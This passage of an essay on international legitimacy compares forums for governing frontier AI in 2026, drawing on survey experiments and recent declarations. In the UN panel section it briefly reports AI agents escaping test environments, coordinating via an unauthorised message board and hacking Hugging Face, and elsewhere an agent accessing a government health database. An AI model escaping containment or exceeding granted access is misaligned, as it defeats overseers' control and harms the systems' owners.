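The main formal exception was the UN Security Council. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against terrorist financing in 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 2001. That month the Council made most of the convention's provisions compulsory for all UN members. Members had given general consent to such decisions in the UN Charter, but few had expected the Council to write general laws. It did so again in 2004, after the discovery of Khan's network, when it required every state to control exports related to nuclear,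 chemical and biological weapons. Supplier states had long applied similar rules by choice. The Council consulted more widely this time and held a debate in which more than 50 governments spoke.

Krisch found much more change outside formal law than within it. Powerful governments increasingly worked through informal, exclusive groups such as FATF and the small group that wrote the Copenhagen Accord. These groups could act faster and gave their members more control. They left the principle of consent intact but made it less important, because much of the real rule-making happened outside formal law. Consultation and regional representation only partly made up for the weaker role of consent.

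As Krisch acknowledges, three cases cannot establish a general trend. All three also come from fields where the pressure to cooperate was especially strong, and the UN tax and cybercrime negotiations show that governments can move a subject from a club into a universal forum. Still, Krisch's account fits FATF well, because FATF's rules have spread to nearly every country without a treaty that any of those countries could have refused to ratify.

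### What pressure can obtain

Pressure works best when the club controls something the outsider needs and asks for something the club can easily check. Laws are easy to check because they are public and a reviewer can compare them with a model text. A government that wants to keep its banks connected to the international financial system may pass a law even if it thinks the club has no right to demand it. It also need not believe the rules work well (output legitimacy) to pass the law, since fear of losing business can be enough.

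Enforcement is harder to obtain this way because it depends on thousands of decisions by police, bank staff and customs officers, most of which outsiders never see. Officials who regard a rule as foreign or pointless can file the required reports without investigating anyone. Money and training can help if officials lack the means to act, but not if they or their government do not want to. A fair part in making the rules might make both more willing, although the evidence from FATF does not test this directly.

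Threats also have less effect on governments that are already isolated. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist for years, and further financial restrictions can take little more from them. Large economies are difficult to pressure because banks do not want to lose their business. FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, one of its own members, which helped persuade it to change its law, but FATF has never applied comparable pressure to the United States. The lists therefore have most influence over small and middle-sized countries that depend on foreign banks, and these are not necessarily the countries where weak controls do the most harm.

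Export controls can delay a purchase without the buyer's consent, but they give the buyer a reason to find another seller or develop the technology itself. They work as long as all the important suppliers cooperate. If a buyer becomes a supplier, the club has to win the cooperation of a government it once refused to supply.

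## Survey experiments on what makes international organizations seem legitimate

Countries on FATF's grey list changed their laws quickly, but that does not show whether anyone there accepted FATF's right to set the rules. Researchers study acceptance separately from pressure by giving people different descriptions of international organisations and asking how much confidence they have in them. Most of these studies survey ordinary citizens, and a few survey officials.

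### How a survey experiment isolates a cause

An ordinary poll might show that people who think the UN is fair also have more confidence in it. But the confidence may come first, since people who like the UN for other reasons may assume that it treats countries fairly. In a survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which information each person receives.

Suppose 2,000 people read about an invented organisation that limits the most advanced AI models. Half read that 20 countries wrote its rules, and the other half read that every country could help write them. The rest of the text is identical. Everyone then rates their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10, and the average is 5.0 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. Because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so the half-point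 difference probably comes from the one sentence that differed.

Small differences can also arise by chance. If the sentence had no effect and individual ratings typically lay about 2.5 points from the average, the average ratings of two groups of 1,000 people would differ by more than about 0.2 points only one time in twenty. With groups of 100, that threshold would be about 0.7 points, so a half-point difference would be weak evidence of an effect. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds such a threshold.

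### Six statements about the UN and the IMF

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) compares the input and output sides of legitimacy, meaning an organisation's procedures and its performance. It uses a late 2016 survey of 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey tested three qualities of both procedures and performance: democratic, technocratic (efficient and expert) and fair.

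The experiment described each quality in a single sentence, such as "all countries have an equal say in UN decisions on military conflicts." About 820 people received each kind of statement, while a control group received none. Everyone then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Each person did this three times, for the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) work on financial crises.

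The table shows how much each statement raised average confidence compared with the control group. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Statement | Quality | All three | IMF | UN, conflicts | UN, climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy in affected countries | Democratic performance | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 | (0.22) |
| It responds on time | Technocratic procedure | 0.46 | 0.46 | (0.32) | (0.29) |
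| It holds its meetings in public | Democratic procedure | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.35 | (0.07) |
| It benefits everyone equally | Fair performance | 0.38 | 0.34 | (0.29) | (0.20) |
| Its actions are effective | Technocratic performance | 0.37 | 0.38 | (0.23) | (0.16) |
| All countries have an equal say | Fair procedure | 0.26 | (0.20) | (0.16) | (0.08) |

All six statements raised confidence when results were pooled across the three topics. The researchers conclude that people care about both procedure and performance, and that theories based on only one are mistaken. The effects are modest, but the largest is about as large as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN's security work and the IMF.

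The statements about an equal say and about effectiveness are the most relevant to the choice of forum. The effectiveness statement had a slightly larger effect, but the difference is too small to rank the two. The true effect of an equal say could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.46. Speed, which clubs claim as their advantage, counts as a procedure here and had one of the larger effects. A club could therefore gain support through its procedures as well as its results.

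The experiment may also understate how much people value equality between countries. Five countries have a veto in the UN Security Council, and the IMF gives larger economies more votes. Respondents who knew this had reason to disbelieve the statement about an equal say. Some Americans may also have taken the statement to mean that their country would lose influence.

Five of the six statements had a significant effect for the IMF, two for the UN's work on conflicts and none for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of organisations with more power. The IMF has far-reaching authority, while the UN climate body has very little. This explanation fits Scharpf's argument that heavier burdens need stronger justification. If they are right, people would judge a body with binding powers over AI on many grounds, as they do the IMF.

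But people also know less about the IMF than about the UN, so new information may have affected their views of the IMF more. The survey took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have had firm opinions about climate talks. Three topics are too few to tell these explanations apart. Each topic also had fewer answers than the combined analysis, so the experiment could have missed small effects on individual topics.

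Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, also report results from the same survey for four regional organisations, including the African Union and the EU. No statement had a significant effect for any of them, though each regional sample came from only one country. The effects were strongest in the United States, so the four-country average is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

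### Power, purpose and openness

People might distrust an organisation that solves problems in secret, or one that is fair but very powerful. In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) tested several features at once by showing 4,092 people in Germany and the United States pairs of invented organisations with randomly assigned features. Respondents rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. This design, called a conjoint experiment, estimates the effect of each feature while the others vary.

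| Change in the description | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| From limited to extensive power over member countries | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| From confidential to public information about decisions | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| From a say only for powerful countries to a say for citizens | +0.63 | +0.55 |
| From benefiting some countries more to benefiting all equally | +0.37 | +0.32 |
| From solving few important problems to solving most | +0.39 | +0.29 |

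Extensive power lowered confidence, but openness about decisions raised it by more than twice as much. Describing an organisation as having "some" rather than "limited" power made no difference. Many people would therefore probably accept a fairly powerful organisation if it were open about its decisions. An earlier American experiment by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, which Dellmuth and Tallberg cite, found that even majority voting and automatic domestic enforcement of international decisions had no significant effect on legitimacy.

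Procedures mattered somewhat more than performance here, which supports the case for input legitimacy. But giving citizens a say had the largest effect, and a universal treaty process gives equal votes to governments, including some that their citizens did not elect. These answers therefore support negotiating at the UN only indirectly.

Confidence also depended on the organisation's purpose. Compared with keeping the peace, promoting free trade lowered confidence by 0.40 in Germany and 0.18 in the United States. Working on climate change lowered it by 0.31 in the United States, where Republicans reacted negatively to that purpose. People might therefore judge the same AI agreement differently depending on whether politicians present it as a security measure or economic regulation.

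The main results exclude respondents who failed an attention check, in which they were asked to select both red and green regardless of their favourite colours. About a third of Americans and nearly half of Germans failed. Including them changed the results only slightly, although the effect of free trade disappeared in the United States.

### Praise and criticism from politicians and campaigners

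Most people don't read an organisation's rules, so they often learn about its procedures from someone with an interest in praising or attacking them. In 2010, for example, the Norwegian politician Jonas Gahr Støre called the G20 "a self-appointed group". *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) tested how much such messages matter by surveying 9,673 people in Britain, Germany and the United States in January 2015. The survey asked about the UN, the IMF, the WTO and either the EU or the North American trade agreement NAFTA.

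Each message praised or criticised an organisation for either how democratic it was or how well it solved problems. The message came from the respondent's government, from most civil society organisations or from the organisation itself. Praise raised confidence by 0.24 points on the 0–10 scale, and criticism lowered it by 0.28. The effects did not differ significantly between messages about democracy and messages about problem-solving.

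The source of the message mattered more. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.36 points. Praise from the international organisations themselves had no significant effect, though confidence in them fell when they admitted faults. Criticism from the respondent's own government lowered confidence only among people who identified with a party in power. A government left out of a club could therefore turn its own supporters against the club's rules, but would probably have less influence over everyone else.

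Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism is more powerful than praise, but their figures support this only weakly. The two effects differ in size by just 0.04 points. The statistical test they report seems to show that praise and criticism move confidence in opposite directions, not that criticism moves it more. For messages from governments and civil society, praise had the larger effect.

Messages changed people's opinions of the UN, the WTO and the IMF more often than their opinions of the EU and NAFTA, probably because people already had firm views on those two after years of political argument. Opinion about a new AI organisation would probably be easier to change at first and harder once parties had taken sides.

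Farsan Ghassim, a political scientist at Oxford, tested similar messages on a much wider public. The 2021 survey asked more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya and Turkey, about the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Criticism by governments and protests by citizens had only limited effects, which varied by organisation. The organisations' own statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally offset the loss of support from criticism and protests. A club accused of excluding others may therefore benefit from responding, even if praising its own record does not otherwise raise support.

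### Support for clubs and for a different UN

Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, studied the choice of forum more directly, with conjoint experiments about climate clubs, conducted in the United States and India. Support for small-group agreements was generally low, but it rose with certain designs, especially when the club combined benefits for members with sanctions against countries that stayed out.

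Sanctions can make a club more popular in the countries that found it, but outsiders already resent clubs that impose costs on them. The United States and India are large emitters that a climate club would probably want as members. People in a small island state might be much less enthusiastic than Americans or Indians about sanctions that could fall on their own country.

People who don't support clubs may still dislike the UN's present rules. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) asked people to choose between alternative versions of the UN. They ran the survey in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a more democratic UN. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* explains that the versions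 differed in how they divided votes between countries, whether some members had a veto and how binding decisions were.

LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* reports widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. People also favoured giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly, and the most popular option was often not the one the UN uses now. So public support for the UN does not amount to support for one vote per government.

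Ghassim and colleagues also found that preferences depended on whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence. Votes in proportion to population would favour India, for example, while equal votes would favour small states, though none of the six countries surveyed is small. This complicates any appeal to fairness, because people in different countries could all demand a fair process and still reject each other's proposals.

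Ghassim's later work, summarized in *New Oxford/Dublin research*, reports even broader support for international authority, with majorities in favour of a democratic world government that deals only with global issues. The summary appears on the website of a movement that campaigns for this idea. Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answer, whereas a real world government would sometimes overrule their country.

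### Knowledge, wording and the choice of countries

Many of these experiments assume that people know little about international organisations and will use whatever information they get. That assumption may be out of date. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) cites polls suggesting that citizens have medium to high knowledge of global governance on average. People who already know an organisation well may be harder to influence with one sentence of information.

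People can have general knowledge of international organisations without knowing how each one makes decisions. Dellmuth and Tallberg describe a study in which Koru and Mutz surveyed the same Americans five times. The respondents' views of international organisations were fairly stable, but they rarely distinguished one organisation from another. In an experiment, Republicans considered even an invented organisation more liberal when told it was international rather than national. It may matter little to voters like these whether a club or the UN wrote a treaty.

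People's views of an international organization do seem to depend on which country leads it. In experiments by Arias and Hulvey in Brazil and France, also summarised in that review, people saw the UN as less legitimate when they learned that China held leadership positions in it. American leadership had a weaker negative effect. Even a universal forum can therefore lose support if one great power appears to control it.

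The experiments also measure only immediate reactions to a few words. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that this probably underestimates real effects, because people hear about an organisation's qualities repeatedly. But people also hear the opposite from its critics, and they forget much of what they hear. Dellmuth and colleagues cite research in which survey experiments matched real behaviour well, but that research does not show how long these particular effects last.

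The choice of countries is a larger problem for comparing clubs with universal forums, because many objections to clubs come from developing countries. Germany and the United States appear in all of Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiments above. The 2016 survey included the Philippines and South Africa, but it was conducted online when just over 40% of Filipinos and just over half of South Africans used the internet, so it probably missed many of the people with the least contact with international organisations. Ghassim's ten-country survey is broader, but it tested the effects of criticism and self-defence rather than a choice of forum.

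None of these experiments was about AI. They suggest which features people notice in an organisation, but people might have other concerns about a limit on AI, such as jobs, national security or distrust of technology companies.

### From public opinion to ratification

People can have confidence in an organisation without accepting its rules. Legitimacy in Scharpf's sense matters most when a rule goes against someone's interests. An engineer may have great confidence in the UN and still oppose a UN rule that would close the laboratory where she works. The experiments above do not test whether people would obey a rule that goes against their interests.

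Citizens also rarely decide whether to ratify a treaty. The exceptions are referendums, such as those in which the Swiss voted to join the UN and the British voted to leave the EU. Otherwise, public opinion influences the decision through governments and legislatures, which also listen to industry, the military and allies. The US Senate, for example, objected to the Kyoto Protocol over competition and economic harm. Dellmuth and Tallberg find that researchers know much more about what shapes public opinion on international organisations than about how that opinion affects the organisations.

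Public reactions may matter more after a treaty takes effect. Kiratli's *Audience Costs for International Organizations* presents experimental evidence that organisations suffer politically when they fail to keep their commitments. A forum that gained support by including every state could therefore lose some of it if the treaty achieved nothing.

### Do fair procedures make states comply?

The people who run international organisations see much more of how governments behave than the public does. For *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) emailed about 12,000 officials at 35 organisations in 2021, including the IMF, the WTO and the UN refugee agency. They described an invented organisation and asked how far its members would comply with its rules. They varied who produced the organisation's expert knowledge, how it monitored members, how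 it punished violations and who took part in decisions.

The 978 officials who answered expected better compliance when all members could take part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominated. The difference was 0.145 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Replacing public criticism with economic sanctions had a similar effect of 0.170 points. Neither outside experts nor stricter monitoring made a significant difference.

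Tokhi and colleagues' conclusion that legitimacy leads states to comply is too strong, because they measured the expectations of officials who do not work for the governments that decide whether to comply. These officials may also believe in fair procedures as part of their profession. The results also depend somewhat on how "don't know" answers are treated. When the researchers excluded people who gave them, the effect of open decisions fell to 0.083 and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of sanctions fell to 0.119 but remained significant.

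Only about 8% of the officials contacted took part, and those who did may differ from those who ignored the email. Low response rates are hard to raise. *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2024) reports a similar rate among World Bank staff, and found that offering staff the chance to win a shopping voucher lowered the rate to about 5%.

Even so, the experiment is useful because it tests fairness and punishment together. Officials who see whether governments comply or cheat gave the two roughly equal weight, which suggests that neither is enough on its own. Public criticism and economic sanctions also overlap more in practice than in the survey, since FATF's grey list punishes countries mainly by naming them.

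In *Equality Matters* (2012), Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman examined real peace agreements in civil wars. Negotiations with fairer procedures tended to produce terms based on equality, such as equal treatment or equal shares, and agreements with such terms lasted longer. The equal terms accounted for the link between fair procedures and lasting agreements.

This study comes closer to measuring actual behavior than any survey does, but it still shows only a correlation. Enemies who are ready for peace may both negotiate more fairly and keep their promises. A civil war also has far fewer sides than a global treaty, so we can't infer from the study whether every state needs a seat. It does suggest that a fair procedure helps mainly by improving the terms. If so, a universal forum might gain little from hearing every state unless it changed its draft in response, and a club might gain some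 of the same benefit by consulting outsiders and revising its own draft.

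## AI in 2026: coalitions, the United Nations and the two leading powers

Governments are already choosing forums for frontier AI, although researchers know little about how people would judge these forums. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations raised it.

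Some governments are working on AI in coalitions, nearly all take part in UN discussions, and the United States and China have begun to discuss it with each other. So far these efforts have produced appeals, voluntary commitments and a new organisation, but no binding limit on what developers may build or release. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not limit model capabilities either.

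### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The largest coalition of states that want tighter control formed around a one-page appeal, which the leaders of Finland and Norway published on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signers: 21 leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission.

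The signers ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

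Suppose one threshold covered models that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could do this, the institution would convene governments. The call doesn't specify whether they could then stop the release. It also doesn't specify who would make testing mandatory, because the signers address that request to companies, not lawmakers. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the call as demanding binding government oversight, which is stronger than the call's actual wording.

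Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The others include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye, which makes it harder to dismiss the call as a Western project. The text also warns, as developing countries have asked, against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. But no country from Latin America or South Asia signed at the launch. Neither did the United States or China, where the leading developers are based, so the signers are mostly asking for control over models that other countries' companies build.

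The signatures also show little about who wrote the text. The Finnish president's office presents it as an initiative of President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, which other leaders joined. Kenya's signature therefore shows that its president agreed with the requests, but not that Kenya helped to draft them.

Støre once called the G20 "a self-appointed group". This coalition avoids part of that criticism because it does not claim to make rules for anyone, leaves the proposed institution to the UN's members, and lets any other leader sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission supported it by the next day. But signing requires very little of a government, so a longer list would not show that the signatories are ready to accept a limit.

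### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments agreed on more detailed commitments, this time with some of the companies that would have to carry them out. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video.

The list of governments that signed grew from six to nine in a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A tenth company, Sakana AI, appears only on the Canadian list.

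The wording also changed. The Dutch version, unlike the Canadian one, includes verification among the areas that need urgent results. A declaration can grow and change this easily because it creates no legal duties.

The declaration contains three sets of commitments. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. All three groups promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

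Several of these promises have wide exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing what it does. The signers will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

They also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For a company based in France, those authorities answer to a government that signed. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. If Washington sets no strict standard for frontier models, the promise requires little of these companies in the United States.

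Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration's text supports this criticism. Google, Meta and China did not sign, so even if every signatory complied fully, several of the most important developers would not be covered. The promise about shutdown mechanisms is still useful, because outsiders can ask each company whether it has one and when it last tested it.

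Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call are among the nine governments in Paris. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye are not among the nine. They may have had objections, or may not have decided yet, since the declaration was still open to new signers.

Like the September call, the declaration draws on earlier voluntary efforts. These include the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan and other governments developed principles and a code of conduct for generative AI, and safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul. It also relies on a network of governments that compares methods for testing advanced AI. Such work could one day supply the tests for a binding limit, but no one is required to pass them yet.

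### A panel and a dialogue open to every state

At the UN, governments have focused on establishing facts and talking to one another. In 2025, the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had outlined both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the two bodies, and the five Nordic countries welcomed the start of those negotiations in a statement published by Sweden Abroad.

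The panel assesses evidence and has no power to make rules. It published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, around the time the Assembly opened in September. According to a summary by the Center on International Cooperation, the brief describes a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A common account of such events is useful in a negotiation because governments that distrust each other's intelligence agencies, or the companies involved, may accept the facts from a UN panel.

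The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the General Assembly. Most earlier efforts were national, regional or limited to more exclusive groups such as the G7 and the OECD.

In their Geneva statements, governments disagreed about the purpose of AI rules. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base them on international human rights law. The statements from Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments. That is plausible, but a government may have left the subject out of a short statement only because it had other priorities.

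Many participants also called for coordination, but according to EJIL: Talk! they said very little about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace and security. The most consistent theme was access to the technology and the ability to govern its use. EJIL: Talk! identifies this as the subject on which the Dialogue could actually deliver commitments.

The co-chairs of the Dialogue later published a summary, which *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists among the UN's recent AI initiatives. Such a summary is the chairs' own account of a discussion. It can record disagreements that a negotiated text would hide, but no government has to agree with it or act on it.

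### The Security Council's briefing

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

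France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. That bears on international peace and security, the Security Council's main responsibility. If the Council accepted the argument, it could in principle make rules for every UN member, as it did on terrorist financing in 2001. But the September meeting was only a briefing, and any of the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so such a resolution looks unlikely for now.

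### Two calls for a convention

Two governments that supported the September call also want UN members to consider a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI.

Four days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, more tentatively asked governments to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar compares the proposed convention to the climate convention. Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution that could set technical standards for AI, as existing UN bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy.

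Balakrishnan considers it too late to call for a halt, because the great powers are rivals and companies have so much money at stake. He compared the rules he wants to traffic lights, which mean the same thing to drivers in Beijing, Moscow and New York. The comparison is a good argument for common signals, but drivers also gain directly when everyone stops at a red light, whereas a developer that stops while its competitors continue may lose its lead.

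Neither speech started a negotiation. The General Assembly would normally have to adopt a mandate first. If the process took five years, as it did for cybercrime, a mandate adopted today would produce a finished AI treaty in late 2031, which states would then have to ratify.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has instead founded its own organisation outside the UN. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes international cooperation and governance.

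The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

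By November the number had reached 38, and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. The available account is a blog post, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), which quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying China was "taking the lead" in ratifying. This suggests that most other members had not yet done so.

President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. It is to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries. Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly over the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, that would be fewer than 40 places each, so the offer is useful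 but small.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO also falls short of that standard, because only about a fifth of the UN's members have joined. But it is larger than the coalition behind the September call and seems to include many more developing countries. China says others are welcome to join.

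A government can join one group and still support another. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised WAICO in July as a potential leading institution for global AI and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. A middle-sized country may gain from belonging to both, since WAICO offers training and ties with China, and the call's safety requests require little of it.

### What Washington and Beijing accept

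After a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also planned a separate dialogue on AI for November, but that the Chinese statement gave few details. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without being instructed to, Washington could use a working channel to explain this before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. The channel would not stop either country from building such an agent.

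The American government opposes global rules more openly than China does. At the July Dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. In Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

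The United States and China differ less in what they do than in what they say. Neither signed the September call at its launch or the Paris declaration, and although China supports cooperation, it has not shown that it would accept a binding limit on its own developers. The United States also joins groups when they serve its aims. One is Pax Silica, which is concerned with secure supplies of AI technology, computer chips and minerals and includes India, Japan and Britain. Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains* reports that Norway has joined as well.

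### How the forums compare

| Forum | Members | Speed | Content so far | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | Support from 20 countries on the first day | Requests for testing, common standards and a possible institution | None |
| Paris declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Signed at a one-day meeting | Promises on evaluation, shutdown and incident reports | None |
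| WAICO | 38 founding members | A year from China's proposal to signing | Cooperation and training | A treaty that creates an organisation, not limits on models |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Dialogue open to all; nearly 170 states attended | Almost two years from the Compact to the first Dialogue | Expert briefs, discussion and a co-chairs' summary | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | Can act within weeks | One briefing on frontier AI | Could bind all UN members but has not |
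| Proposed UN convention | Would be open to all | No negotiation yet | Ideas from Singapore and Türkiye | Would bind states that ratify it |
| US-China channel | 2 countries | Agreed at a three-day summit | Communication about incidents | A summit commitment with few published details |

The small groups have been faster, as supporters of clubs would expect, but they have not agreed on deep commitments. The Paris signers needed a text that companies would accept, and the governments among them have no authority over developers in the United States or China. A coalition whose members share an aim can still produce weak commitments if the activity it wants to restrain takes place elsewhere.

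The universal forums are slower, but the Dialogue's lack of a treaty is not a failure, because its mandate is to discuss. It has the broadest participation of any AI forum so far but the least influence over what developers do. A treaty can also require little of developers. WAICO's founding agreement is more formal than the Paris declaration but less demanding of the companies that build frontier models.

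### What developing countries want

In speeches at the UN in September, developing countries disagreed about whether AI needs limits, who should set them and what should come first. Jahangir and Hendrix collected the statements quoted here.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made the clearest demand for input legitimacy, saying that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" because it will affect every state. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in shaping the rules. South Africa had signed the September call three days earlier, so it evidently sees no conflict between working with a coalition and wanting a wider say.

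Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group make a similar complaint about nuclear technology. Dar, who had signed the WAICO agreement for Pakistan in July, did not reject slower development, so his support might depend on what countries without frontier models would get in return.

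Nigeria objected more to the emphasis on danger. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and promised not to regulate AI preemptively. He objected to government control of innovation, and a more inclusive forum would not resolve that objection.

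India's priority was national choice. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and policies. This position would fit a treaty that left most decisions to governments, as the Paris climate agreement does, but would be harder to reconcile with a common limit on models, whether 20 countries wrote it or 193. India and Barbados might therefore both insist on taking part in a UN negotiation but want opposite things from it.

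Other governments put access first. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for building capacity, and pointed out that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt. Lamola also linked AI to Africa's minerals. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh gave a similar warning about a divide and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

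These requests are easier to combine with safety rules than Nigeria's or Argentina's objections are. An AI agreement could offer computing power or training, much as the ozone treaty offered money and technology. But access can conflict with safety. Sharing a medical model poses few problems, whereas giving every country the most capable models would create more places from which a dangerous one could leak.

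Speeches in the General Assembly are a limited guide to what governments would accept in a treaty, because leaders speak partly to voters at home and none was responding to a draft with specific duties and costs. Still, the speeches make it doubtful that the Global South has a single demand that any one organisation, including China's, could answer.

### Meetings planned for 2027

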